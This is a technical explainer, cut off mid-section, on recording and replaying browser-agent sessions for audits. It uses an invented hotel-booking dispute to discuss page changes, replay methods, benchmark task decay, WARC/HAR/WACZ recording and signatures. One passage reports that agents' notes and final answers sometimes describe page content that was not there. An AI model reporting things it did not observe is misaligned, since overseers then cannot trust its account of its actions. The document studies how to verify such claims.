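# Replaying browser agent sessions after the web pages have changed

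## Why an action log stops working when the page changes

A browser agent is an AI system that uses a web browser to carry out tasks such as comparing prices, filling in forms or booking rooms. It opens addresses, clicks, scrolls and types. The software around it usually keeps an action log, a timestamped list of the agent's actions in order. If a dispute comes up months later, people would naturally check the log and rerun it to see what the actions did.

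Replaying an action log often fails because the log records what the agent did but not the web pages it acted on. Those pages are on other people's servers, and the site owners redesign them, change prices and withdraw offers without telling past visitors. A click that landed on a "Reserve" button in March may land on an advertisement in June. It may also land on the same button with different terms, which is worse because nothing signals that anything is wrong. Web archivists, software testers and researchers who build agent benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring agents) have each run into part of this problem, and most of the methods for dealing with it come from them.

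### How a browser builds a page

On most modern sites, the browser builds a web page from several files. It sends a request to a server, which returns HTML, a text that describes headings, paragraphs, forms and images. From the HTML the browser builds a tree of elements called the DOM, in which a button might be inside a form and the form inside a column. The HTML also names other files, such as images, style sheets that set the page's appearance, and scripts, which are programs that run inside the browser. The browser requests each of these files separately, often from other companies' servers.

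Then the scripts run. They add, remove and rewrite DOM elements. They also request data, such as a price or a list of available rooms, and write it into the page. A page can make dozens of requests before the visitor does anything, and every click or scroll may trigger more.

The page on the screen depends on all those responses and on the browser's cookies (small pieces of data by which a site recognises a returning visitor), window size and clock. Two people who open the same address in the same second can therefore get different pages. Someone who saves only the HTML may end up with an empty layout, without the important text that a script would have added.

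### What an action log holds

Logs differ between agents, but published designs give a fair idea of what they contain. *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) describes a small agent model from Microsoft that receives a screenshot and the current address at each step, writes some brief reasoning, and then issues one action. The possible actions include clicking or typing text at a pair of pixel coordinates, scrolling, visiting an address, going back and ending the task. For *WebCanvas*, Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) recorded human demonstrations on live sites in slightly more detail, saving the type of action, the coordinates, any value entered, and the selector path, which describes where the target element is in the DOM. A selector path is one kind of locator, the description an action uses to find its target.

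Screen coordinates and element descriptions both make sense only relative to a page that the log does not contain. "Click at 912, 640" assumes a particular layout, and "click the second button in the booking form" assumes an element tree that contains such a form. Without the page, a reader can tell that the agent clicked something but not what it was.

### An invented example: the hotel booking

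The following case is invented. On 3 March 2026 a browser agent, logged in to its user's account on a hotel site, books a room for a stay in July. The price is 142 euros and the page marks the room "free cancellation". In June the user cancels and asks for the money back. The hotel refuses, and the room page now carries the words "non-refundable". The log of the session ends like this:

| Step | Time | Action | Target |
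|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 14:06:31 | open address | room page, with the dates of the stay |
| 10 | 14:06:58 | click | "Reserve" |
| 11 | 14:07:40 | type | guest's name |
| 12 | 14:08:12 | click | "Confirm booking", at 912, 640 |

The four log lines don't show which cancellation terms were on the page when the agent clicked, because they contain neither the price nor the terms. Reopening the address from step 9 loads the June version of the page. Even a copy of the HTML from March might not help. Suppose the HTML had an empty box for the terms, and a script requested them from the server by sending the room number, the dates and a session identifier. If the server returned a price and a code for the cancellation rule, and the script turned that code into the words "free cancellation", those words were never in the HTML.

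The page also has to be checked at two separate moments, because the agent saw the label at step 9 but committed the user at step 12, on a booking form that may or may not have repeated the terms. Less than two minutes passed between these steps, but sessions can run much longer. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agent Operator took between 29 and 1,370 seconds per task on several hundred live-web tasks. A price or an offer could change during the longer sessions.

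To save memory, Fara-7B keeps only the three most recent screenshots in its input, along with all its earlier reasoning and actions. If the hotel agent worked the same way, the screenshot of the room page would drop out of its input at about the time it pressed "Confirm booking", and the agent would rely on its own notes to finish the purchase.

Those notes may well be in the log, but they are better evidence of what the model wrote than of what the page displayed, because models sometimes report things that were not there. If the reasoning stored at step 9 contains the phrase "free cancellation, within budget", the page may not have shown either. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) observed in *An Illusion of Progress?* that agents' final answers are prone to contain inventions. Their automatic scoring uses screenshots and actions instead of those answers, though the first reason they give is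 fairness between agents, since some return no final answer. Awadallah and colleagues built a checker that compares an agent's answer with its screenshots to catch claims the screenshots don't support, such as calorie counts for a smoothie recipe. A note that agrees with a saved image of the page is good evidence of what the page displayed, but without the image, the only source is the agent whose behavior is being checked.

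### Four things that change

"The page has changed" can mean several things, and an investigator who does not distinguish them will look for the answer in the wrong place.

**Content** is the text, prices and pictures on a page. In the hotel case, the words "free cancellation" changed to "non-refundable". The same clicks can still go through after such a change, and the result looks like a confirmation. *WebFovea* (2026) reports that, of 100 public tasks its agent attempted from a live-web benchmark, 13 had reference answers that did not match the site, either because the data had changed or because it had used a different definition from the start (for instance, global warming potential over 100 years instead of 20). It proposes storing a timestamped screenshot with each reference answer, which would also have helped the hotel's customer.

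**Page structure** is the arrangement of elements in the DOM and on the screen. The hotel site might move its confirmation button from the right-hand column to the foot of the page without changing a word. The log would then break even though the terms were the same. Because a redesign makes selector paths obsolete, Pan and colleagues marked progress through a task, where they could, by the address the agent had reached instead of by an element on the page. Addresses hold up better, but Xue and colleagues point out that rules of this kind also fail when a site changes its addresses or functions.

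**Server state** is the data on the website's side, such as stock, accounts and orders, that determines what a page displays. On 3 March the hotel had a room free for the dates in July. By June it may have none, and the room page may then show no terms. The agent also changed the server state itself when step 12 added a booking to the account, so replaying the log would start from a different state than the original session did. *TimeWarp* (2026) gives changes in underlying data as one reason against scoring agents on the live web, because a task's recorded outcome stops being a reliable answer to score against.

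Visitors can see different versions of a page even when the site hasn't changed. Akkil and colleagues observed that the sports site ESPN may use entirely different layouts in different countries, some without ice hockey on the homepage, that Amazon adapts its language to the visitor's location, and that European visitors see cookie banners that others don't. The browser can matter as much as the country. In *RMSWeb*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had to run 43 tasks on the Cambridge Dictionary site separately because the way their browser normally identified itself triggered the site's bot defences.

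People suspect this last possibility less often than they should. The person who opens the hotel page in June may not be logged in, or may be searching from another country or for other dates. The hotel may have offered free cancellation only to members, including the agent's user. In that case, other visitors would have seen the "non-refundable" label in March too, and the hotel never changed its page.

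These kinds of change overlap. When a room sells out, for example, both the server state and the page's content change. A structural change becomes apparent as soon as a logged click misses its target, but detecting a change of content or audience requires a record of the earlier page.

### Four kinds of replay

"Replay" is just as loose a word. It covers four procedures that run different things again and answer different questions.

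| Kind | What runs again | Question it answers in the hotel case |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing replay | nothing; someone looks at what the session saved | Which words were on the screen at step 9, and at step 12? |
| Page replay | the page's own scripts, fed with recorded server responses | How did the page behave? |
| Action replay | the logged actions, without asking the model | Do the same clicks still lead to the same place? |
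| Agent re-run | the model, which gets the task again and chooses its actions afresh | What would the agent do now? |

Viewing replay is the most direct way to answer the customer's question. If the session saved a screenshot at step 9 that shows the label, the matter is nearly settled, apart from doubts about whether the image is complete and unaltered. But a screenshot contains only what was visible. Suppose a small link beside "free cancellation" opened a panel with a deadline, and the agent never clicked it. The hotel might then be within its rights to refuse a refund in June, but no screenshot from the session would show the panel. Page replay might show it, if the recording, in an archive format such as WARC or HAR, includes the response that supplies the panel's content.

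Action replay needs a page to act on, which can be a replayed page or the live site. On the live site, the results describe the site as it is on the day of the replay, which makes action replay good for detecting change. *PersonaTrail* (2026), a benchmark, replays recorded sessions on the live web without a model, which costs little, and keeps a task if at least three attempts reach the page where the original session ended. If fewer than three do, its maintainers assume that the website has changed. They don't assume that the task has become impossible, since a redesign can break the recorded clicks while the task remains feasible. They try to keep such tasks by naming a new target, such as a product that has come into stock.

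A successful replay is also limited evidence about the original session. If someone repeated steps 9 to 12 on the hotel site in June and every click worked, they would learn that those steps still lead to a booking, but not what the terms were in March. They would probably also book a second room.

An agent re-run is the furthest from the original event. The model's outputs vary, so it may choose different pages even when none of them has changed. Awadallah and colleagues call evaluation on the live web "high variance" and therefore report averages over three independent runs. If a re-run books the hotel room again, that is weak evidence that the agent tends to book such rooms. If it stops at "non-refundable", that is weak evidence that it notices such labels. Both results matter to someone deciding whether the agent is fit for further use, but neither is much evidence of what the customer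 was promised.

Only viewing replay and page replay can by themselves show the pages as they were on 3 March, and both require someone to have saved more than the action log at the time. The other two can also do this if they run against recorded pages or a frozen copy of the site, as they do in some benchmarks.

### How fast logged tasks go stale

The best figures on how long a log remains usable without saved pages come from two benchmarks that researchers revisited after a year or more. Mind2Web, released in 2023, contains 2,350 tasks on 137 websites, and each task comes with a human demonstration and stored copies of the pages. WebVoyager, from January 2024, contains 643 tasks on 15 live sites.

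| Who checked | Sample | Interval | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 780 Mind2Web tasks, none with dates or times in them | about one year | task no longer applies on the live site | 96 tasks (12%) |
| Xue and colleagues | 650 Mind2Web tasks, drawn at random | about two years | task invalid, or recorded route to the answer outdated | 47% |
| Awadallah and colleagues | all 643 WebVoyager tasks | a little under two years | task impossible and beyond rescue | about 48 tasks (7%) |
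| Awadallah and colleagues | the same 643 | the same | task feasible only with new dates | another 50 tasks (8%) |

The 12% and 47% in the first two rows don't show that expiry rose over a year, because the two studies sampled and counted tasks differently. Pan and colleagues discarded every task with a time-sensitive description, the kind that expires soonest, before drawing their sample, and they counted only tasks that had expired completely. Their 12% excludes another 142 tasks, which they dropped because of vague wording and the difficulty of defining checkpoints. Xue and colleagues sampled 650 tasks from the whole dataset and also counted those whose recorded demonstration no longer matched the site. The 47% describes that sample, not the 300 tasks in Online-Mind2Web, the benchmark they built afterward. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) states that nearly half of Mind2Web's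 original tasks became outdated within two years, without mentioning that the figure comes from a sample and includes tasks whose demonstrations no longer matched the site.

The broader criterion is more relevant to action logs, because a log fails when any one of its steps fails, even if the task can still be completed another way. If each step has a probability *q* of still working, and the steps fail independently, then a log of *n* steps works with probability *q*ⁿ. With *q* = 0.93, a log of 8 steps works 56% of the time, and a log of 12 steps, like the hotel booking, works 42% of the time. Real steps do not fail independently, since one redesign can break many at once, so these numbers only illustrate how a site that seems barely changed to a visitor can still break half the logs recorded on it.

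After assembling their 542 surviving tasks, Pan and colleagues replayed the stored demonstrations periodically and had to repair 18 of them within three months. At that pace, they would repair about 13% a year. This is close to their 12% figure for expired tasks, but a repair is not the same as an expiry, so the match may be a coincidence.

Owning the websites does not remove the problem either. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) built 65 artificial sites, which they fully controlled, and recorded human demonstrations for 369 tasks on them. When they later tested their scoring programs, they used the 183 demonstrations that were still valid on the current version of the sites and that passed the task's own check. That count does not show how many of the other recordings were excluded because the sites had changed and how many failed the check for some other reason,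 so it cannot be used to calculate how often site changes made a recording invalid.

Booking tasks go out of date fastest. Alongside Fara-7B, Awadallah and colleagues released a benchmark of 609 tasks, many of which involve flights, hotels and tickets. They vouched for the tasks only through the end of November 2025, and they were still running their own evaluations that month.

The WebVoyager figures depend on who sorted the tasks. Akkil and colleagues compared how different developers had repaired the same 643 tasks. Browser Use, an open-source agent framework, removed 55 as impossible, while Skyvern removed 8 and Convergence removed 3. The developers of Google DeepMind's Project Mariner and OpenAI's Operator removed some tasks but did not publish how many. Others removed none. Akkil and colleagues judged that many of the 55 were merely hard, and that Skyvern had also made some tasks easier,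 in one case by asking for a recipe with at least 4.5 stars when the original task required five.

More than 75 of the tasks contain fixed dates, which groups also handled inconsistently. One group moved them eight months ahead, while many others gave no details. The choice of date affects a task's difficulty when an agent must click through a calendar month by month, because a more distant date takes more clicks to reach.

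A count of removed tasks depends on how much repair the evaluator was willing to do, as well as on how much the web has changed. The count can also come from earlier work. Liu and colleagues (2026) exclude 55 WebVoyager tasks as outdated and beyond repair by new dates, and describe the remaining 588 as a set based on Browser Use. Browser Use had already arrived at the same two numbers, so this is most likely an old list reused rather than a fresh measurement. Newer benchmarks are designed to allow for decay, so that fewer tasks need repair later. Akkil and colleagues replace fixed dates with relative ones, such as a stay that begins 20 days after the test. In *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) favour tasks whose answers do not depend on the date or on any single website, and they publish a policy for finding and retiring tasks that still go stale.

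These researchers measured whether an agent could still do a task, or whether the recorded route still worked. They did not set out to measure how long an audit log remains useful, and their figures are a poor guide to that. An agent could complete "Book a room at this hotel" as easily in June as in March, and the recorded route might still work, even though the one label that matters to the customer is gone. Conversely, a task to book a room for a date now past can no longer be done, but the hotel's cancellation terms may be unchanged.

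The samples also differ from ordinary agent work. Pan and colleagues removed tasks with dates, and when Awadallah and colleagues wrote their own tasks, they chose ones that need no login. A log that someone has to audit will often record a session inside a personal account that ended in a dated purchase. Such logs probably go stale faster than the benchmarks did, but these percentages don't measure that, and someone who has only the hotel log cannot use them to work out how likely it is that the March page can still be seen.

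## Recording the session: snapshots, WARC and HAR files

If the agent had saved the room page on 3 March, the hotel's customer would not need to estimate how fast pages expire. The page has to be saved during the session, because the browser discards the DOM when the tab closes, and afterwards only the hotel can say what its server sent. The kinds of recording differ mainly in how much of the page a person can run again later.

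### Screenshots and page files

A screenshot records the words, prices and layout as the browser drew them, and an investigator can mark the logged coordinates on it. If the screenshot was taken just before step 12, a dot at (912, 640) shows whether the agent clicked "Confirm booking" or something next to it. The image and the coordinates must use the same scale. Some agents shrink the screenshot before passing it to the model, so the recorder should also save the window size and the scale factor.

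An ordinary screenshot lacks whatever the browser didn't draw, such as text further down the page, closed panels and the addresses behind links. A full-page screenshot captures the text further down, but some tools resize the page to take it, which may make the site load more material or change its layout, so it is safer to take the ordinary screenshot first. Both kinds of screenshot allow only viewing replay.

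A self-contained page file adds text that people can search and elements they can inspect. Chrome can save a page as MHTML, which packs its HTML, images and style sheets into one file. SingleFile, a browser extension, embeds the same material in an ordinary HTML file. Both save the page after its scripts have run, so the file contains the words "free cancellation" even if the server sent only a code for them. Both normally leave out the scripts, so a saved "Reserve" button does nothing and this file also allows only viewing replay.

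SingleFile's default settings also remove hidden elements to save space. If the panel with the cancellation deadline was closed but already in the DOM, the defaults would delete the text the hotel is most likely to rely on. Anyone saving pages for an audit should turn off the option to remove hidden elements.

### Recordings of the DOM

A DOM snapshot keeps the whole element tree, including hidden elements. If the recorder also saves each element's position on the screen, an investigator can work out which element lay under a click instead of judging by eye. A common shortcut, asking the browser for the page's current HTML, misses text typed into form fields because the browser holds that text separately. Such a snapshot could show an empty box at step 11, where the agent typed the guest's name.

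Single snapshots also don't capture what happens between them. The open-source library rrweb does this by taking one full snapshot, then logging every later change to the DOM with a timestamp, along with scrolling, mouse movements and typing. Its player uses this log to rebuild the page and play back the session. Someone could see that the label read "free cancellation" at 14:06:40 and had changed by 14:06:55, which two widely spaced screenshots might miss.

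rrweb offers viewing replay because its player does not run the site's scripts, although the result looks like a live page. In its usual configuration, rrweb stores the addresses of images rather than the images, so a replay in June may fetch June's picture from the hotel's server, a case of live leakage. It also cannot record the contents of a frame that belongs to another company unless rrweb is running there as well. Hotel sites often place the card form in such a frame, so part of the booking page at step 12 could be blank in the replay.

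Playwright, a browser-testing tool from Microsoft, can write a trace containing DOM snapshots from before and after each action, screenshots, and a network log. One advantage for agents is that the trace links each action to the page it acted on. It covers only actions that went through Playwright, so if a person took over the browser to type a password, those keystrokes would not appear as steps.

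In 2025 and 2026, companies that rent out browsers for agents offered a feature called session replay. Browserbase and Hyperbrowser built theirs on rrweb in 2025, and the other common form is plain video. Despite the name, both are for viewing a session, not rerunning it. A customer who wants to rely on these recordings needs to know which form the service keeps and when it deletes them, since a refund dispute can begin months after an agent makes a booking.

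### Traffic and script execution

Replaying a page requires a full traffic recording, which stores each request with its response. Even a full recording will lack a panel's text if the site fetches that text on the first click and the agent never clicked the panel during the session.

A page replayed from recorded traffic alone may differ from what appeared on the screen, because scripts read the clock, draw random numbers and depend on which response arrives first. A screenshot is easy to take during the session and gives the investigator something to compare the replay with.

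A browser execution record, which requires a modified browser, also logs what scripts did as they ran, for example which script requested the terms and which element it then changed. The research format .web holds this kind of record, and researchers have compared its accuracy with that of WARC and HAR. Another design logs every outside input to the browser, including clock readings, random numbers and network data, so that the same build of the browser can repeat the run exactly. Either would show how the label got onto the page, but the operator must have installed the special browser before the session and, for exact repetition, must keep a copy of it.

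For an agent that spends money, a sensible minimum is to record a screenshot and a DOM snapshot before every action, plus the full network traffic. A reviewer can quickly check the label in the snapshots, which is the more likely need, and use the traffic to investigate how the page behaved.

### Inside a WARC file

WARC is the usual format for storing traffic long term. Libraries and web archives designed it for crawlers, programs that fetch pages automatically, but it stores an agent's session just as well. A WARC file is a sequence of records, each with a header of named fields, a blank line and a block of content. ISO 28500, the standard that defines the format, requires every header to include an identifier, a type, a date and the length of the block.

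Library of Congress' *Sustainability of Digital Formats* lists eight record types. Six of them matter for a recorded session:

| Record type | What it could hold in the hotel case |
|---|---|
| warcinfo | the recording software and its version, the operator, the browser's description of itself |
| request | the full request that the browser sent, including cookies |
| response | the full answer from the hotel's server, including its headers |
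| revisit | a note that the browser fetched something identical to content already saved |
| metadata | a description of another record, such as the line of the action log that belongs to it |
| resource | a file without any server exchange, such as a screenshot |

The remaining types are conversion, for content that an archive has moved to a newer format, and continuation, for the later pieces of a record too large for one file.

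At step 9 the agent opened the room page, and the page's script then asked the hotel's server for the terms. The response record for that second exchange might read:

```
WARC/1.1
WARC-Type: response
WARC-Record-ID: <urn:uuid:5b0c7e1a-3d52-4f0e-9a41-7c2d8e6f1b09>
WARC-Date: 2026-03-03T14:06:32.418Z
WARC-Target-URI: https://hotel.example/api/terms?room=214&from=2026-07-10&nights=2
WARC-IP-Address: 192.0.2.17
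WARC-Payload-Digest: sha1:(32 characters)
Content-Type: application/http;msgtype=response
Content-Length: 164

HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Date: Tue, 03 Mar 2026 14:06:32 GMT
Content-Type: application/json
Content-Length: 56

{"room":214,"price":142,"currency":"EUR","rule":"FC-48"}
```

The recorder wrote everything above the first blank line, and the hotel's server sent the rest. The outer length is larger because it counts the server's headers as well as the 56 bytes of data. A request record made at the same time would carry this record's identifier in a WARC-Concurrent-To field, which links the request to the response. It would also contain the session cookie, which may let a stranger act as the user while the session is live.

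The record does not contain the words "free cancellation". An investigator who finds only this response knows that the server sent the rule "FC-48" on 3 March, but needs the script, which is in a different response record, to learn what the page displayed for that rule. The code might stand for free cancellation until 48 hours before arrival, in which case the label on the screen was a shortened version of the rule.

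A digest, or hash, is a short value calculated from data, and it changes if the data changes. The payload digest covers the body of the response, here the 56 bytes. An optional block digest also covers the server's headers. Anyone writing a recorder should test these values against a real file, not the standard's sample, because IIPC, the consortium of libraries and archives that maintains the specification, has an open report that the sample digests are invalid. The sample SHA-1 value in the field definitions has 24 characters, but a real one in the same notation has 32.

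Three features save space or time at the cost of completeness:

- Revisit records usually omit the body and point to an earlier copy. If a company's recorder removes duplicates across all its sessions, the room page from 3 March may sit in a file from February that the company has since deleted. Turning off duplicate removal between sessions avoids this.
- A server may answer "304 Not Modified" when the browser already has a copy. The recorder then writes a revisit record without content, and if the browser got its copy before recording began, the recording contains the page nowhere.
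- A recorder may cut off long responses. ISO requires it to add a WARC-Truncated field to a response that it knows it cut, with a reason such as length, time or disconnection. An investigator can search for the field before trusting a file.

### Finding a record, and the WACZ package

WARC has no compression of its own. ISO recommends that software compress each record separately with gzip and join the results, so that a program can jump to one record and unpack it without reading the rest. To know where to jump it uses an index, commonly in a format called CDXJ, with one line per record. The line for the terms could look like this:

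```
example,hotel)/api/terms?from=2026-07-10&nights=2&room=214 20260303140632 {"status":"200","mime":"application/json","offset":"48211","length":"402","filename":"data.warc.gz"}
```

The host name is reversed so that records from one site sort together. Common Crawl's *CDXJ Index* defines the offset as the position in the file where the record begins, and the length as the record's compressed size. The sample line published by pywb, a widely used replay program, has the same 14-digit time, which is precise only to the second. If the hotel's page requested the terms twice within one second and got different answers, the address and time in the index would not be enough to distinguish the two records. The records themselves may still have different times, since WARC 1.1 allows up to nine decimal places in the seconds. The older version, IIPC's *The WARC Format 1.0*, allowed only whole seconds.

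WACZ puts the recording, the index and any notes in one ZIP file, because they easily get separated when people copy them. Webrecorder's *Announcing WACZ Format 1.0* (2021) gives a second reason for using ZIP: software can read parts of a ZIP file over a network without downloading all of it. The ZIP contains a folder of WARC files, a folder of indexes, a list of pages and a manifest with the size and hash of every file. To open a page, the player looks up its address in the index, gets the offset and length, and reads only that part.

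The current WACZ specification is a draft that, in Webrecorder's words, "has no official standing of any kind", though the Library of Congress documents the format. The risk to a recording is small, because the traffic inside a WACZ is ordinary WARC, and a person can unzip the file and use the WARC data directly.

### HAR compared with WARC

A HAR file is a single JSON document containing a list of entries, each with a request and its response. The format comes from performance testing. Browsers export it from their developer tools, and developers can read it as text to find out why a page is slow. W3C drafted a specification for HAR but never made it a finished standard.

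| | WARC | HAR |
|---|---|---|
| Time | start of capture; duration only in an optional metadata record | start of request, total duration, and a breakdown into phases |
| Page it belongs to | no field for it | pageref, optional |
| Request | separate record with the full message | parsed into method, address, headers, cookies and posted data |
| Response body | as received from the server | decoded text, or base64 for binary data; absent if the browser no longer has it |
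| Server address | WARC-IP-Address | serverIPAddress, optional |
| Hash of the content | two optional fields | none |
| Sign that content is cut off | WARC-Truncated | none |
| Recording software | warcinfo record, optional | creator, required; browser, optional |
| WebSocket messages | no specified form | no specified form |
| Screenshots and other files | resource record | no specified form |

HAR is the better format for reconstructing a sequence of events, since it links requests to pages and records how long each request took. However, it may not preserve the original bytes of a response body. According to the HAR documentation on pkg.go.dev, the text may come from the server or the browser's cache, and unless the software encodes it, it has already been unpacked and converted to a common character set. A hash of the text therefore can't be relied on to match the payload digest in a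 WARC of the same session.

Software has also implemented the HAR format inconsistently. *The Sad State of HAR* (ericlaw, 2015) found that Chrome 47 offered to save a HAR file "with content" but left the content out, while Microsoft's browsers stored binary data without marking how they had encoded it. Those versions are long obsolete, and Chrome has since added its own field for WebSocket messages. It is still worth opening a test file to check that the bodies are there before relying on a recorder. Recent versions of Chrome also strip cookies and login headers from exported HAR files by default, which protects privacy but leaves a less complete record of what the browser sent.

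Playwright writes its HAR file when the browser session closes, so an agent killed at a time limit may leave no HAR file. A WARC recorder appends each record as it finishes, so the records from before a crash remain readable. A tool on PyPI converts HAR to WARC, but it cannot restore original bytes or missing bodies. For an audit, it makes sense to record WARC from the start and also keep a HAR file for the timings.

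### Where to record

Nearly all web traffic is encrypted between browser and server, so a recorder has to run at one of the ends or, like a recording proxy, decrypt the traffic in between. The operator installs the proxy's certificate in the agent's browser so that the proxy can decrypt each message, save it, encrypt it again and pass it on. warcprox is a recording proxy that writes WARC files. mitmproxy, which developers use to inspect traffic, stores it in its own format and can export HAR.

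The other place to record is the browser's debugging interface, which lets a program control the browser and monitor what it does. Many agents already operate their browser this way, so recording requires no new connection. An extension such as ArchiveWeb.page uses the same interface from inside the user's everyday browser, which is convenient when the user is already logged in, though a hosted agent browser may not allow extensions. A Chrome extension without debugging rights can read addresses and headers but not the content of responses.

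Recorders miss different things depending on where they capture the session. Many of the gaps come from two features of modern sites, service workers and WebSockets. A service worker is a script that a site installs in the browser, where it can answer the page's requests from its own store. A WebSocket is a connection that stays open so the server can send updates, such as a new price, without waiting for a request.

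| | Decrypting proxy | Debugging interface |
|---|---|---|
| Response from the browser's cache | misses it, because nothing crosses the network | reports it and marks it as cached |
| Response from a service worker's store | misses it | reports it to the page's recorder |
| Request that a service worker makes itself | records it | misses it unless the recorder also attaches to the worker |
| WebSocket messages | mitmproxy keeps them; other proxies may not | reports each message |
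| Response bytes as sent | records them | receives them after the browser has unpacked them |
| Page or frame behind a request | must infer it from headers | reports it |

People who build archives disagree about how much the unpacking matters. Archive Team, a volunteer group that saves endangered websites, rates archiving tools in *The WARC Ecosystem*, partly on whether they preserve the exact traffic. According to *Is it true*, a thread on Webrecorder's forum, the group rejected ArchiveWeb.page, saying that the debugging interface cannot capture headers and transfer encoding correctly. Webrecorder replied in the thread that the browser does remove the transfer encoding, which is how a server splits a response into pieces for sending, but that in its experience the headers have been "fairly complete".

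For the hotel dispute, Webrecorder's argument is stronger. Splitting the terms into pieces for transfer didn't change them, and WARC 1.0 defines the payload as the body with transfer encoding removed. The objection has more force if the other side doubts the file itself. A browser-based recorder has to assemble the server's message from parts supplied by the browser, and the block digest covers that assembled version, so exact bytes recorded by a proxy would leave less to explain.

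A proxy can change the session because the site connects to the proxy instead of the browser. The technical details of the proxy's encrypted connection may differ from those of a normal browser, and bot defences may react to that. Emptying the browser's cache before the session, while keeping the login cookies, closes the first gap in the table with few drawbacks. Blocking service workers closes the second but can alter how a site behaves, so the operator should note it in the recording. Running both recorders at once is the most thorough option, and the investigator can then use the browser's reports of cached responses to work out what to look for elsewhere.

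A recorder that uses the debugging interface can also lose response bodies. The browser first reports that a response has arrived, and the recorder then requests its body. If the browser leaves the page in between, it may have discarded the body. At step 12 the agent's click leads straight to a new page, so the last responses on the booking form are at risk. A recorder that holds each response until it has copied it avoids the loss but slows the page slightly.

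### Tying each action to the page before it

With a perfect recording of the traffic and a perfect action log, an investigator may still be unable to tell which page state a click belonged to. The recorder should join them while the session runs, with a shared clock, a step number and a page identifier. An entry for step 12 could look like this:

```
{"step": 12, "page_id": "p4", "action": "click 912,640",
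 "seen_at": "2026-03-03T14:08:05.310Z", "seen_image": "12-seen.png",
 "acted_at": "2026-03-03T14:08:12.046Z", "before_image": "12-before.png",
 "before_dom": "12-before.html"}
```

The entry has two images because the page can change while the model chooses its action. Here, nearly seven seconds pass between the screenshot the model received and the click. If the label changed in that time, the first image shows the label the agent based its decision on, and the second shows what it actually accepted by clicking. The difference can matter in a dispute. A log that keeps only the model's input lacks the second image, and a screenshot taken after the click may show only the confirmation page.

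The step number remains reliable when clocks disagree. They often do if the agent's program runs on one machine and a rented browser on another, so both should take their times from the same source or record the difference. The Date header in each response offers only a rough check against the server's clock. In ISO's sample record, it is 104 seconds earlier than the capture time, and a cached response can carry a much older date.

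Even when all timestamps come from one clock, a request's start time doesn't show when its data arrived. Suppose the booking form requested the current price at 14:08:11.900 and the response took 400 milliseconds. The response's WARC date would be earlier than the agent's click at 14:08:12.046, but the data would have arrived at 14:08:12.300, too late for the agent to have seen it before clicking. HAR files record each request's duration, and WARC files can record it in an optional metadata field called fetchTimeMs, so an investigator can calculate when the data arrived. The script then needs a moment to change the page, so the DOM snapshot is the deciding evidence of what was displayed.

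The page identifier is needed because the address often isn't enough to tell pages apart. Many booking sites replace the room page with the form without changing the address, and an agent may have the same address open in two tabs. The recorder should assign a new identifier whenever the browser loads a page, and preferably also when a script replaces most of the page.

WACZ can store all of this. Each entry in its page list must have an address and a time, and may have an identifier and other properties, so a recorder can add the step numbers. According to GitHub's *py wacz*, the standard packaging tool can copy an existing page list into the package unchanged and include a folder of log files, which would suit the action log. Inside a plain WARC file, a metadata record can hold the log entry and point to the screenshot's record through the field WARC-Refers-To. That field takes only one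 identifier, so an entry with two images and a DOM snapshot needs to list the other two records in its own text.

### Hashes, timestamps and signatures

In June the hotel may reply that the customer has edited the recording. The digests inside a WARC file cannot disprove this, because anyone who can change the file can also recalculate them. A hash helps only if somebody kept it where the customer could not change it. Aturban, Alam and colleagues (2019), in *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework*, therefore publish the hashes of archived pages separately and store copies of the hashes in several independent archives.

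Aturban and colleagues give the example of Joy-Ann Reid, an American television host who claimed in April 2018 that someone had tampered with her old blog or with the Internet Archive's copies of it. The Internet Archive denied that anyone had hacked its pages. The researchers argue that independent hashes would have made a stronger case that the archived copies had not changed since capture. Hashes could not have shown whether someone had tampered with the blog itself, because a blog altered before the archive visited it would also have produced consistent hashes.

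Aturban and colleagues hash pages as the archives play them back, because anyone who compromised an archive could probably also change the hashes it supplies. But archives often add their own code and rewrite links during playback, which makes it hard to get the same hash twice, and the results are not expected to match the hashes in the WARC files. Someone who has the recording file can avoid this problem by hashing the file itself.

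In a WACZ package, the manifest contains a hash for every file, and a second small file contains a hash of the manifest. Signing the manifest's hash therefore covers the whole package. Kreymer, Cushman and Summers describe two ways to sign it in *WACZ Signing and Verification*.

With an anonymous signature, the recording software signs the package with a private key and includes the matching public key. A checker can confirm that the holder of that private key signed the package and that nothing has changed since. But anyone can alter the file and sign it again with a new key. The signature becomes useful when the key's owner has shared the public key some other way, ideally before any dispute.

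The stronger version identifies the signer by an internet domain. The signing service uses a key that a certificate authority has certified for that domain, and a separate timestamp service signs the result with the current time under the RFC 3161 standard. A checker then confirms that the hashes match, that the domain matches the certificate, and that the package's stated creation time is within ten minutes of the timestamp. A proposal on GitHub would add such timestamps to anonymous signatures too. For evidence, the timestamp may often be more valuable than the signer's name.

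Suppose the agent's operator had the package timestamped on 3 March. Anyone forging the "free cancellation" label would have had to do it that day, before the user had cancelled and there was a refund to dispute. A timestamp from June would show only that the package hasn't changed since June, when the user already had a motive to forge the label.

None of this proves that the hotel sent the page. The browser and server share the keys that encrypt their connection, so either could produce a convincing transcript on its own. Kreymer and colleagues say that their method requires trusting the client that made the recording, or a third party who observed it, and that current web standards provide no way around this. An operator could point the browser at a fake hotel site and sign the result. WARC does not help either, because the ISO standard doesn't cover recording the server's security certificate.

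A valid signature also doesn't show that the recording is complete. Every check still succeeds if the recorder failed to save the response with the cancellation deadline, or if the customer removed it before signing. The investigator has to look for gaps, for example by comparing the requests the browser reported with the responses in the file. It also helps if the party running the recorder gains nothing from the outcome. A recording from an outside service is more credible than one from the customer's own laptop, even if both are signed the same way.

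The customer will want to remove session cookies and card details before handing the package to the hotel, but any removal breaks the signature. The operator can keep the signed original sealed and give the hotel a redacted copy. The digests of untouched records will still match, and a neutral expert with access to both versions can confirm that only the private data was removed.

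## Serving recorded responses back to the browser

In a page replay, a program replaces the hotel's server and answers the browser's requests with responses from the WARC or HAR file. But the browser doesn't send exactly the same requests in June as it did in March, so the program has to decide which recorded response, if any, matches each request. A wrong match can make the page show a price the hotel never quoted.

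### From request to response

Each request goes through the same steps:

1. The browser sends a request, for example for the list of free rooms.
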